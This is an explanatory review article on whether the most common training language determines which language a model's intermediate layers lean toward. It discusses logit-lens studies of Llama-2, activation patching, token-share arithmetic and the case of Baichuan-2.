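# Does Training Data Determine Which Language Anchors a Language Model's Intermediate Layers?

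## How a language can be read from a model's intermediate layers

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. Developers train such models on trillions of words, which are mostly English for most of the well-known models. These models still write usable Chinese, French and Russian. Since 2024, researchers have looked at how they process a non-English input to produce a non-English output, and have often found something that resembles English in the intermediate layers.

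The obvious explanation is that the most common language in the training data anchors a model's intermediate layers. If so, a network trained on nine parts English to one part everything else should have intermediate layers that are closest to English, a network trained mainly on Chinese should have layers closest to Chinese, and a network trained on an even mixture should favour no language. Testing this requires a way to assign a language to the layers, which contain long lists of numbers rather than words.

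### From text to hidden states

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, a fragment of one, a single character or a single byte. Llama-2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, including "flower". Most Russian words have no token of their own in this vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits them into several.

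A tokenizer's fertility in a language is the average number of tokens it uses per word. The minimum is 1, which a tokenizer reaches only if its vocabulary contains every word in the text (*How Good is Your Tokenizer?*, 2020). English comes close, but most languages don't. For the Llama 3.1 tokenizer, *The African Language Tax* (2026) gives 1.23 tokens per word in English, 1.70 in French, 2.12 in Hausa and 2.89 in Yoruba. Fertility could be much higher with older tokenizers. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) puts Hindi at 7.5 tokens per word under GPT-2, a model from 2019. The gap also appears with matched vocabulary in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), where a list of 75 words averages 1.39 tokens per word in English with the Llama-3.1-70B tokenizer, 1.80 in Mandarin, and slightly over 2 in German, Dutch and French. Fertility matters here because it is much easier to tell which word a model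 is about to produce when the whole word is one token.

Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and that vector passes through a stack of layers. The smallest Llama-2 has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The 13-billion version has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers, the 70-billion version 80 layers and 8,192 numbers. Each layer adds something to the vector it receives:

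h_i^(j) = h_i^(j−1) + f_j(h_1^(j−1), …, h_i^(j−1))

Here h_i^(j) is the hidden state, the model's vector for token position *i* after layer *j*. Layer *j* computes the function f_j. Its inputs include the hidden states of all earlier positions, so a word near the start of a prompt can affect the prediction at the end. The vector has the same length after every layer.

After the last layer, the model turns its hidden state into a prediction. It multiplies the state by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row of *d* numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Each token's score, or logit, is the sum of the products of the corresponding numbers in its row and the hidden state. The score is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so token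 *t* with score z_t gets probability exp(z_t) / Σ_u exp(z_u).

### The logit lens

The logit lens, a technique from 2020, performs this final step early. Take the hidden state *h* after some intermediate layer, apply the rescaling that the model normally applies before its output (the final normalization), and compute

p = softmax(W_U h)

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as if the computation had stopped at that layer. The method requires no extra training, only access to the model's weights.

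The logit lens isn't guaranteed to produce meaningful output at intermediate layers. A network could perform exactly the same computation as Llama-2 but rotate its vectors into a new coordinate system at every layer, and the logit lens would produce gibberish until the final layer. The method tends to work on real models because each layer only adds to the vector it received, so a direction that represents "flower" at the final layer often represents roughly the same thing some layers earlier.

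### "Fleur", "flower" and 花

This line of research began when Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the lens to Llama-2 in *Do Llamas Work in English?*. They were testing a popular belief that chatbots think in English and translate at the last moment. Llama-2 suited the test because Meta had published the languages of its training data. According to the table reproduced in *MEXA* (2024), the data was 89.70% English, 8.38% "unknown" (partly program code) and 0.17% German, the next largest share. Chinese made up 0.13%, but out of two trillion tokens that is still 2.6 billion, enough for the model to handle simple tasks in Chinese.

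One of the prompts lists four French words, each with its Chinese translation: *vertu* and 德, *siège* and 座, *neige* and 雪, *montagne* and 山. It ends with *fleur*, the Chinese label, and an opening quotation mark. The correct continuation is 花, which Llama-2-7B ranks first after its last layer. The logit lens returns "flower" when applied to the same position at intermediate layers. The prompt contains no English, even in its labels, which are in French and Chinese.

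A single prompt is weak evidence, so Wendler and colleagues needed a set of prompts whose next token was obvious and belonged to only one language. This rules out tokens like "an", which appear in English, French and German. They searched Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words that are a single token and whose English translation is also a single token, and found 139, mostly nouns. For each word, the probability of Chinese at a given layer is the lens probability of the Chinese token, and the probability of English is that of its English translation. The two need not add up to 1, since other tokens also have some probability.

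They then translated the list into German, French and Russian and removed words that begin with the same token as their English version. The French *photographier*, for example, shares "photo" with "photograph". This left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. For the many words that take several tokens, they summed the probabilities of every token that could begin the word. For "flower", the sum covers "f", "fl", "flow" and so on, with and without a leading space.

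There were three tasks:

- Translation, as in the *fleur* prompt. The main test used 353 prompts from German, French or Russian into Chinese.
- Repetition, where the prompt shows Chinese words each followed by itself and the model has to copy the last one.
- Cloze, where the model fills a gap in a sentence. A sentence about something people use to play soccer and basketball calls for "ball", in whichever language the prompt is in. GPT-4 wrote the English sentences and a translation service produced the other versions.

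The probability curves for the translation and cloze tasks look alike at all three model sizes. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English word has noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rises steeply and then declines, while the Chinese word's slowly grows. The curves cross, and the Chinese word's probability rises sharply over the last five layers.

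The entropy of the lens distribution measures how widely it spreads over the vocabulary. A uniform distribution over 32,000 tokens would have an entropy of about 15 bits, and the early layers are near 14. Entropy drops sharply at the same layers where the probability of English rises, then rebounds slightly as Chinese replaces English. The lens distribution is therefore concentrated during the English phase, rather than drifting towards common tokens, and English has more probability than Chinese, the language the model is about to output.

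The one exception came when Llama-2 repeated Chinese words. Chinese then rose together with English or even faster, whereas English still came first when the model repeated German, French or Russian words. Wendler and colleagues suspect the tokenizer is the cause, because every Chinese test word is a single token, compared with only 13% of the Russian ones.

Two more small checks provide some evidence that the pattern generalizes. In Estonian, where only one of the 99 words had its own token, Llama-2-7B again passed through English when translating but not when copying. Its success rate on the cloze task was 0%, so the Estonian cloze curves mean little. Mistral-7B, from a different developer, behaved like Llama-2 on Chinese.

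Wendler and colleagues published their paper in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in August 2024. It is best taken as a starting point because it covers one family of models, plus a brief look at a second, on word puzzles with short and mostly concrete answers. But its basic observation has held up. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) reran similar word tests on Llama-2-7B and found that English words kept a relatively high probability even when neither the source nor the target language was English.

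### Translation into English, or concepts that lie near it

Wendler and colleagues distinguish two interpretations of the lens returning "flower". The first is that the model translates *fleur* into the English word, works with that, and converts the result into Chinese at the end. The second is that the intermediate layers represent the abstract concept of a flower, which isn't a word in any language but lies closer to the English token than to the Chinese one.

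A toy model makes the difference concrete. Suppose hidden states have only three numbers. The first encodes the concept, positive for flower and negative for snow. The second encodes language, negative for English and positive for Chinese. The third is free for anything else, and no token uses it. The rows of the unembedding matrix are then:

- "flower" = (1, −1, 0)
- 花 = (1, 1, 0)
- "snow" = (−1, −1, 0)
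- 雪 = (−1, 1, 0)

If the model has literally translated *fleur*, its hidden state is (1, −1, 0), identical to the row for "flower". The scores are 2 for "flower", 0 for 花, 0 for "snow" and −2 for 雪. The state (1, −1, 5) gives the same scores because W_U multiplies the third number by zero, even though most of the vector's length lies in that number. The third number might encode that the answer has to be in Chinese, along with other context that later layers will use. The normalization step would shrink all four scores equally without changing their ranking. The logit lens therefore cannot distinguish a hidden state that matches the English word's row from one that only has a component in that direction.

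English can dominate the probability curve even when the state's lean towards English is fairly mild, because softmax exaggerates small differences between scores. For the state (10, −2, 0), the lean towards English is a fifth the size of the concept component, but the scores are 12 for "flower" and 8 for 花, which makes "flower" about 55 times as likely.

In the real Llama-2 no direction is completely invisible to the unembedding matrix, but the token vectors occupy the space very unevenly. In the 70-billion model, a quarter of the principal components (the directions along which the vectors vary most) account for half of the total variance. Wendler and colleagues used this unevenness to get at the part of the hidden state that the lens misses. They defined a quantity called token energy:

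E(h)² = [average over tokens t of cos²(h, u_t)] / [average over token pairs s, t of cos²(u_s, u_t)]

where u_t is the row of W_U for token *t* and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The numerator measures how well the hidden state lines up with token vectors in general. The denominator is the same quantity for the token vectors among themselves. Low token energy means that most of the state points in directions with little bearing on the immediate prediction.

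For translation into Chinese on the 70-billion model, this gave three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the lens distribution | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

Wendler and colleagues interpret the three phases as follows. In the first, the model assembles tokens into words and larger units of meaning, and is not yet working on the next token. In the second, it operates in a "concept space", where English tokens lie nearest because so much of the training data was English. In the third, it picks the word in the target language and drops whatever the output doesn't need, so token energy rises. They conclude that the model's internal common language consists of concepts biased towards English, and that English is a pivot in a semantic sense rather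 than a purely lexical one.

The token energy figures fit this account, but they are weaker evidence than they may appear. Even at the end of the network, where the hidden state only has to specify a Chinese token, energy reaches only about 30%. The argument that the model represents concepts rather than English words therefore depends on the difference between 20% and 30%. A state that combined a complete English word with a lot of contextual information would also have low token energy. The account of the first phase is even more conjectural, because the measurements there show little more than that the lens detects nothing.

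### What interventions add

To learn more, researchers have to change hidden states and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they run a model on two prompts, copy a hidden state from the first run into the same layer of the second, and let the second run finish.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, gave Llama-2-7B two translation prompts. One was to translate the word for "book" from German to Italian, and the other was to translate the word for "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last position from the first prompt into the second. Copying it at layers 0 to 11 had no effect, and the model still produced the Chinese for lemon. At layers 12 to 16 it produced *limone*, the Italian for lemon. From about layer 17 on it produced *libro*, the Italian for book. So the state at the last position carries the output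 language before it carries the concept. It does so around a depth where the logit lens curves for Llama-2 show no language yet, which is direct evidence that the logit lens misses some information.

In their second experiment, Dumas and colleagues took the hidden states for one concept from five prompts, each with a different input language (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian), and inserted their average into a French-to-Chinese prompt. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should have been an unusable blend. Instead, the probability of the correct Chinese word rose. They saw the same improvement in five other models, including Llama-2-70B and Aya 23, which its developers trained specifically to be multilingual.

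This is good evidence that the model uses a representation common to the input languages. It does less to distinguish the two readings, because averaging would also have been harmless if the model had turned all five input words into the same English word. The experiment rules out a separate translation route for every pair of languages, but leaves open how close the common representation is to English.

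Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested the English component directly by patching Gemma 3, a 34-layer model from Google, with hidden states from prompts that it had translated well into English. At layers 15 and 16, this switched the output to English, regardless of whether the inserted state came from the same sentence or an unrelated one. At layer 16, both kinds of state brought the output 28.5 points closer to the English reference translation on chrF++, a score for overlapping character sequences and words. The sentence's content started to transfer only at layer 17. On a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy with the matching state rose from 0.22 when it was inserted at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17, while accuracy with states from other questions stayed around 0.25, the level of random guessing. The choice of a specific non-English target language settled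 later, at layer 24. The same three stages appeared in Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1.

An English signal that works equally well for any sentence looks a lot like the second number in the toy model, a shift towards English that can be separated from what the text is about. This favours the concept reading. However, the donor prompts had asked for English, so the swap alone locates an English signal without proving that it is the default. Qian and Scherrer also use the logit lens to support that claim. The order in which models resolve output language and content isn't settled either. In Llama-2 the output language came before the concept, whereas in Gemma 3 a non-English output language was resolved well after the content.

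### Latent language, anchor language and shared space

The *latent language* of a model on some input is the language that a stated measurement assigns to its intermediate hidden states. This definition doesn't presuppose either reading. For the *fleur* prompt, the input word is French, the output is Chinese, and the latent language according to the logit lens is English. The definition includes the measurement because nobody observes a latent language directly. Bayazit and colleagues estimate it as a probability for each candidate language given the hidden state, and find that different methods often disagree about the same hidden states.

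An *anchor language* is a latent language that recurs whatever the input language is. English was Llama-2's anchor language on most of Wendler and colleagues' tests, since the model's middle layers gave English for nearly all German, French, Russian and Chinese prompts. A model whose middle layers gave French for French prompts and Russian for Russian prompts would have a latent language for each prompt but no anchor language.

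A *shared space* is something else again: a region of hidden states where texts with the same meaning lie close together regardless of language. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, give both ideas a precise form. Write M(x) for the model's intermediate hidden state on text *x*, and sim for a measure of similarity such as the cosine. Two languages share a space if, for a text *x* in one, its translation *y* in the other and an unrelated text *u* in that same other language,

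sim(M(x), M(y)) > sim(M(x), M(u))

The condition for an anchor compares hidden states with output tokens instead. Take a Chinese text, the Chinese token that continues it, and the English token with the same meaning. English anchors the space if

sim(M(x), English token) > sim(M(x), Chinese token)

When sim is the product of hidden state and unembedding row, this is the logit lens comparison from the *fleur* prompt. Wu and colleagues ran it on ordinary prose, which partly addresses the concern that the Llama-2 result was an artefact of word puzzles. They gave Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages. In early layers, neither token scored above chance. After layer 17, the English token scored much higher than the Chinese token that came next in the text, and it continued to score higher until layer 31.

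Wu and colleagues hypothesize that the dominant training language, the one with the most training data, anchors the space. The definitions here leave out that assumption because whether it is true is the question at issue.

The first inequality can hold without the second. Suppose that in the toy model every text about flowers, whether in French, Chinese or English, produces the hidden state (1, 0, 0), and every text about snow produces (−1, 0, 0). Translations then coincide and unrelated texts lie far apart, so the languages share a space. But the scores for "flower" and 花 are both 1, so neither language is nearer and there is no anchor. If the state for flowers is instead (1, −0.5, 0) and the state for snow is (−1, −0.5, 0), the space is just as shared, but English is its anchor.

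BLOOM, which was trained on a relatively balanced mixture of languages, may be a model with no anchor language. Wu and colleagues compared its hidden states on 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. The hidden states of translations were more alike than those of unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers, as in the Llama models. But when they applied the logit lens to the intermediate layers, no language clearly dominated, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. This second result may only reflect a limitation of the logit lens, since *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) lists BLOOM among the models on which the method fails to produce plausible predictions.

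## The claim that the most common training language becomes the anchor

English leads in Llama-2 and no language clearly leads in BLOOM. Both results are what one would expect if the dominant training language becomes the anchor, but they fit other explanations too. The claim combines four premises, and a model could satisfy some of them without the rest:

- The model has a shared space.
- That space lies closer to the output tokens of one language than to those of the others.
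- Training share decides which language that is.
- Factors that accompany a large share, such as a tokenizer that suits the same language, don't do the work instead.

A shared space requires translations to be more alike in the intermediate layers than unrelated sentences are. Wu and colleagues found such a space in BLOOM and the Llama models, and also in the mainly Chinese model Baichuan-2. A shared space doesn't seem to need a dominant language. For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained a small model on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They decomposed its computations into features, components that each respond to a particular kind of input, and recorded which languages activated each one. The middle layers had the most multilingual features, as they did in the models whose training data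 included English. Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space a "pivot language", but they measured how widely languages share features, so their results don't show which language's tokens the space is nearest to.

The space would have no anchor if it were neutral between languages or specific to each input's language. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* lists both possibilities as alternatives to a space centred on the main training language, and favours an English-centred one. Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, fitted statistical clusters to hidden states and found only weak signs of a dominant language in the middle layers, affecting a fraction of tokens. However, their "language dominance hypothesis" involves implicit translation into the dominant language, which an anchor doesn't require.

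A model whose anchor isn't its most common training language would refute the claim, as would two models that differ only in which language is most common but have the same anchor. Wendler and colleagues attributed English's position in Llama-2 to "overwhelming exposure to English during training", but they had not tested this explanation. They left other language mixes and less English-centred tokenizers to future work. Some later work treats the matter as settled. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) opens its discussion of pivot languages by stating that training data composition "fundamentally shapes" multilingual processing, and supports this mostly with comparisons between released models.

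The premise about accompanying factors is the hardest to establish. Changing the tokenizer or the quality of the text while keeping the language mixture fixed would show it to be false if the anchor moved. In ordinary development, the mixture, tokenizer and text quality tend to change together. A company that wants a good Chinese model collects more Chinese text, probably filters it more carefully, and gives more Chinese words their own tokens, so a language's share of the training data could predict the anchor perfectly without causing it.

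### Why share might matter

During training, the model predicts each next token, and an algorithm computes the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the parameters so that the correct token becomes more likely. It averages this over many tokens at a time. If a fraction *s* of the tokens is in language A and the rest in language B, the average is

g = s · g_A + (1 − s) · g_B

where g_A and g_B are the average gradients on each language's tokens. At *s* = 0.9, language A has nine times the weight of B. Llama-2's training data contained about 690 English tokens for every Chinese one.

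That much is arithmetic, but it doesn't show that English becomes the anchor. The weights may also be less lopsided than they look, because a token that the model already predicts well produces a small gradient. The argument also depends on the model reusing features it learned from English. Suppose it has learned a direction for the concept of a flower, mostly from English text and mostly because this raised the score of the token "flower". When it is then trained on a little Chinese text, it can learn to map 花 onto the existing direction and add a late step that switches the output to Chinese. This probably takes fewer updates than building a separate Chinese feature. The intermediate state would then lean towards the English token, as in the toy model with state (1, −0.5, 0).

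This claim is plausible, but it rests on argument rather than direct measurement. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) came closest to measuring it in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*. They duplicated an English vocabulary so that every token had a twin, then encoded each training text in either the original tokens or the twins. This gave them two "languages" with identical grammar and meaning but no tokens in common. They trained small models on 1.2 billion tokens and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

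With an even split, the model reached a perplexity of 26.1 in each clone. A model trained on only one clone, with half as much text, did better at 25.3, so the two clones interfered with each other. With a 90/10 split, the rarer clone reached 32.8, compared with 48.4 for a model trained on that tenth alone. The average cosine similarity between the vectors for twin tokens was 0.02 with the even split and 0.28 with the 90/10 split. The similarity between gradients from equivalent texts rose from 0.07 to 0.53, so an update on the common clone tended to move the parameters in a direction that also helped with the rare one.

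The result is much weaker for real languages. In a mixture of 90% English and 10% French, with a vocabulary that merged their common tokens, French still did better than it would have alone (29.0 against 34.1). But the hidden states of translations were no more alike than under an even split, the gradient similarities barely differed, and the benefit to French disappeared with longer training. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that models of this size rely on surface features, which clones share but English and French don't.

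Even the clone result does not show that one language acts as an anchor. Cosine similarity is symmetrical, so it can show that two languages have moved closer together but not which one moved towards the other. The result is also in some tension with Harrasse and colleagues' finding that sharing appears in even mixtures. The number of languages may explain the difference. When Schäfer and colleagues trained on ten clones in equal amounts, each clone did benefit from the others, presumably because a small model lacks the capacity to learn ten languages separately.

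### Four predictions

The argument is not specific to English. If a language's share of the training data determines whether it becomes the anchor, a model trained mainly on Chinese should reverse the Llama-2 pattern, with its middle layers closer to Chinese tokens even when the text is English. Wu and colleagues report this kind of reversal in Baichuan-2.

If the claim is right, a model trained on balanced data should have no single anchor, since no language has a clear lead. Finding no anchor would not by itself confirm the claim, because a measurement that fails on the model would give the same result, as may have happened with BLOOM. The claim also doesn't specify what a balanced model should have instead. Its intermediate space might be neutral, or two languages might each be the anchor for different inputs.

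Further training on a new language should move the anchor, because it changes each language's share of the training data. How far the anchor should move depends on whether the earlier training still counts in full.

Finally, the effect should grow with share, though this follows more from the gradient argument than from the premises. English's weight in each update rises steadily with *s*, so a gradual change is more natural than an anchor that is as strong at 51% English as at 99% and flips as soon as another language overtakes English. The argument doesn't determine the shape of the curve, or whether the absolute share matters or the lead over the next language. For example, English at 20% has no lead in a mixture of five equal languages, but it has ten times as much text as any other language if forty others have 2% each. Experiments that vary the mixture while holding the rest of the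 training fixed can in principle separate these possibilities.

### What counts as a language's share

Training share here means a fraction of tokens, but one can also count words, bytes or documents, and the answers can differ a lot. Suppose a corpus has a million words in each of two languages, and the tokenizer's fertility is 1.2 in the first and 2.4 in the second. The first language has 1.2 million tokens and the second 2.4 million. The first language's share of the tokens is therefore

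1.2 / (1.2 + 2.4) = 33%

although it has half of the words. If the developer evens out the tokens instead, the first language ends up with two thirds of the words. A different tokenizer would change the token shares again without anyone touching the text.

Counting bytes gives another answer, because UTF-8, the usual way to store text, uses one byte for an English letter, two for a Russian letter and three for most Chinese characters. Document counts are even less precise, since a document may be a product review or a whole book.

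The gradient argument favours counting tokens, because the model makes one prediction per token. But when a word takes several tokens, the later ones are often easy to predict from the first, and easy predictions produce small gradients. The extra tokens of a high-fertility language may therefore contribute less to training than other tokens do.

A language's share of the training data also depends on whether data with no identified language is counted. English makes up about 90% of all of Llama-2's training data, but about 98% of the part with an identified language.

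A language's share of the training data also doesn't show how much text the model was trained on. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 30 languages in two set-ups. The first kept the total at 100 billion tokens, so adding English reduced the amount of text in other languages. The second kept 90 billion non-English tokens and added English on top. At 60% English, the other languages had 40 billion tokens in the first set-up and 90 billion in the second. The models' error on those languages had risen in the first set-up but was almost unchanged in the second. The study measured prediction error and benchmark scores, not the anchor, but it shows that two models with the same English share can differ in how well they learn other languages.

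Then there is the question of when the model saw the text. Swallow is a Japanese model whose developers took Llama-2 and trained it further. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, list its data as 90% Japanese and 10% English, but this describes only the last 100 billion tokens. Before that came Llama-2's 2,000 billion, of which 0.10% were Japanese. Over the whole of training, Swallow's data was about 86% English and 4% Japanese:

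| | Last stage | Whole of training |
|---|---|---|
| English | 10% | (1,794 + 10) / 2,100 = 86% |
| Japanese | 90% | (2 + 90) / 2,100 = 4% |

A Japanese anchor in Swallow would contradict the claim if the most common language is counted over all of training, but support it if only the last stage counts. An English anchor would do the opposite. Anyone who tests the claim on such a model has to choose a definition beforehand, because otherwise either result could be taken as support.

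Some evidence suggests that the order of training data affects performance. Schäfer and colleagues trained a model on 90% of one clone and 10% of the other, then swapped the proportions halfway through. Each clone made up half of the tokens overall, but the model ended at a perplexity of 26.5 in the clone that dominated first and 24.4 in the one that dominated last. When they trained only on one clone for the first half and only on the other for the second, the model almost completely forgot the first. However, Foroutan and colleagues found that the order in which they introduced languages made little difference to the final error on most of them, as long as training ended on the full mixture. English did gain from an early start, but they attribute this to the larger number of English tokens rather than their timing. Neither group examined which language anchored the intermediate layers.

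### Why comparing released models is weak evidence

The easiest way to test the claim is to download models with different language mixtures and compare their intermediate layers. The trouble is that the mixture is never the only difference. Zhong and colleagues were careful to compare three models of the same size, 13 billion parameters and 40 layers, and their models still differ in several ways:

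| Model | English | Japanese | Training tokens | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.70% | 0.10% | 2,000 billion | 32,000 |
| Swallow | 10% (last stage) | 90% (last stage) | 100 billion after Llama-2's | 43,176 |
| LLM-jp | 50% | 50% | 300 billion | 96,867 |

On Japanese tasks, the logit lens showed English in the middle layers of Llama-2 and considerably more Japanese in those of the other two models. This is consistent with an effect of each language's share of the training data. But LLM-jp's vocabulary is three times the size of Llama-2's, which leaves room for many more whole Japanese words. Zhong and colleagues scored each word by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so a word can score higher just because it takes fewer tokens. LLM-jp was also trained on less than a sixth as much text as Llama-2. With only three models, the comparison can't separate the effect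 of language share from these other differences.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* has the same problem in its comparison of four models. It measures how often the English equivalent of a word appears in the intermediate layers before the model writes that word in another language. For Mandarin, this happened for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. The percentage falls as the number of training languages listed in the paper rises, from 1 for Gemma to 5, 8 and 23 for the others. But the number of languages doesn't show how much of the training data was in each one, and the paper notes that training data doesn't account for the gap between Mixtral and Llama-3.1, since French and German are well represented in both. It suggests that smaller models may rely more on English. Size can't fully explain the differences either, because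 Aya has half as many parameters as Llama-3.1 and relied on English least.

Models also differ in data quality and age. Foroutan and colleagues describe English web text as the most diverse and highest-quality available, so a model trained on more English has usually also been trained on better text. Between models from different years, developers have changed how they collect and filter data and how much of it they use.

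Developers often don't publish each language's share of the training data. Bayazit and colleagues compared up to 12 models without knowing their full training mixtures, so they ranked the models by accuracy on multilingual exam questions and used how well each model predicts text in various languages as a further check. These are reasonable measures of how multilingual a model is but poor measures of share, because a large model trained on trillions of tokens can be good at Turkish even if Turkish was a tiny fraction of its data. They found that their estimates of latent language varied with multilinguality, but that multilinguality alone didn't determine the pattern across layers. Because the shares are unknown, it is hard to say whether this is evidence against the claim or only against the ranking.

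Released models are more useful for refuting the claim than for establishing it. If a model trained mostly on Chinese, with a tokenizer built for Chinese, still had English as its anchor, that would be strong evidence that a language's share of the training data is not the deciding factor, because the tokenizer would also have favored Chinese. If the same model had a Chinese anchor, either the training data or the tokenizer could explain it.

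## Models trained mainly on Chinese

The main candidate for a model trained mainly on Chinese is Baichuan-2, which the Chinese company Baichuan released in 2023. The reversal that Wu and colleagues found in it is hard to interpret because Baichuan's account of the training data has no breakdown by language, and another group that applied the logit lens to Baichuan-2 found more English words than Chinese ones.

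### From token probabilities to language probabilities

Comparing a Chinese word with its English translation only works when each is a single token. Of the six tokens in a Chinese sentence meaning "Today is a happy day", only the one for "today" passed Wu and colleagues' filters. The tokenizer had split most of the rest into pieces that weren't words, and the one other word had no single-token translation.

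To cover whole sentences, they estimated how much of the lens's probability belongs to each language. They did this at each layer of Llama-2, Llama-3, Baichuan-2 and BLOOM, in the versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 English and Chinese sentences from Wikipedia. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model's own tokenizer over web pages in each language and count the tokens. This gives p(w | L), the fraction of tokens in language L that are token *w*.
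2. Use Bayes' rule to get the probability of a language given a token: p(L | w) = p(w | L) · p(L) / Σ_K p(w | K) · p(K), where the sum runs over all languages K.
3. Apply the logit lens to a hidden state *h* and average the language probabilities of all tokens, weighted by the probability that the lens gives each token: p(L | h) = Σ_w p(L | w) · p_lens(w | h).
4. Average the result over all token positions to get one figure per language and layer.

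The prior p(L) is the probability of a language before anyone looks at the token. Wu and colleagues gave every language the same prior, so it cancels out. The probability of English given a token is then the token's frequency in English divided by the sum of its frequencies in all languages.

For an example with two languages, suppose the lens assigns a probability of 0.5 to "flower", 0.2 to 花 and 0.3 to the comma.

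| Token | Frequency in English | Frequency in Chinese | Probability of English given the token | Lens probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "flower" | 0.0099% | 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 花 | 0.0001% | 0.0099% | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| comma | 4% | 1% | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.240 |

The products add up to 0.737, so this hidden state counts as 74% English and 26% Chinese. About a third of the English figure comes from the comma, which isn't a word in any language.

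The equal prior is a cautious choice. If Wu and colleagues had used Llama-2's training shares instead, almost every ambiguous token would have counted as English, which would have built the hypothesis into the measurement. With a prior of 90% English and 10% Chinese, for example, the comma would go from 80% to 97% English.

### The reversal in Baichuan-2

In the two Llama models, English had the highest probability in the intermediate layers when the input was Chinese, and Chinese had the highest probability only in the final layers. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 70-billion-parameter version. In Baichuan-2, by contrast, the intermediate layers were closer to Chinese when the input was English, and the final layers were closer to English. No third language ranked first at any layer of these models, unlike in BLOOM.

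The same measurement identified Chinese as the anchor for one model and English for two others. This is evidence against the idea that English is always the anchor, whether because of its grammar, its alphabet or some quirk of the logit lens.

The Baichuan-2 result is weaker evidence that the model represents the meaning of English sentences in a space anchored by Chinese words, because the calculation adds up probabilities by language and ignores what the tokens mean. A layer whose nearest tokens were unrelated Chinese fragments would score as highly as one whose nearest tokens were good translations. The paired comparison of a token with its translation does check meaning, but Wu and colleagues describe it only for Llama-3. An equivalent test for Baichuan-2 would be to give it the beginnings of English passages and check whether the Chinese translation of the next word scores higher than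 the English word.

In Llama-2 and Llama-3, they added the difference between the hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" at layer 17 while the model continued a Spanish or Chinese text. This shifted the sentiment of the continuation about as well as using the equivalent Spanish or Chinese words did. They don't report this experiment on Baichuan-2 either, so it isn't known whether the Chinese component of its middle layers affects what it writes in English.

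The makeup of the vocabulary also affects this calculation. If 60% of the tokens were Chinese and 40% English, a lens that spread its probability evenly over them would give a result of about 60% Chinese without having detected anything. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), the company's technical report, gives the model's vocabulary as 125,696 tokens, almost four times as many as Llama-2's, with tokens of up to 32 characters to make room for long Chinese phrases. Some of the Chinese signal in the earlier layers could therefore come from the vocabulary, since Wu and colleagues don't subtract a baseline for it in this calculation. The vocabulary can't explain everything, however, because the final layers turn to English when the input is English.

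The models' unembedding matrices also differ. Yang and colleagues noticed that the rows for rare tokens tended to shrink during training, which made training less stable, so they rescaled every row in Baichuan-2 to the same length. A token's score in Baichuan-2 therefore depends only on the hidden state and the direction of the token's row, while in Llama-2 it also depends on the row's length. The lens therefore scores tokens somewhat differently in the two models, though it isn't obvious which language this favours.

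### Is Baichuan-2 mainly Chinese?

Wu and colleagues call Baichuan-2 "Chinese-dominant" and cite its technical report. In the report's section on training data, Yang and colleagues say they trained on 2.6 trillion tokens from web pages, books, research papers, code and other sources. They break the data down by category in that section but don't say how much of it is Chinese. They describe the models as multilingual and present them as a response to open models that focus on English and have limited abilities in languages such as Chinese.

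The label is a reasonable guess from this description, but the exam results that Yang and colleagues report don't settle the matter:

| Model | MMLU (English) | C-Eval (Chinese) | CMMLU (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.7 | 28.9 | 31.4 |
| Baichuan-2-7B | 54.2 | 54.0 | 57.1 |

Baichuan-2 is far better than Llama-2 in Chinese, so its training data almost certainly had a much larger share of Chinese text than Llama-2's 0.13%. But it is also better in English, which suggests it had plenty of English text too. These scores could result from training data that was 70% Chinese, evenly split, or somewhat more English than Chinese.

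A model can also have a vocabulary suited to Chinese without being trained mostly on Chinese data. *Various Lengths, Constant Speed* (2024) describes a different model whose developers added many common and uncommon Chinese characters to the vocabulary. Its corpus had 743 billion English tokens (37% of the total), 555 billion Chinese tokens (27%) and 689 billion tokens of code.

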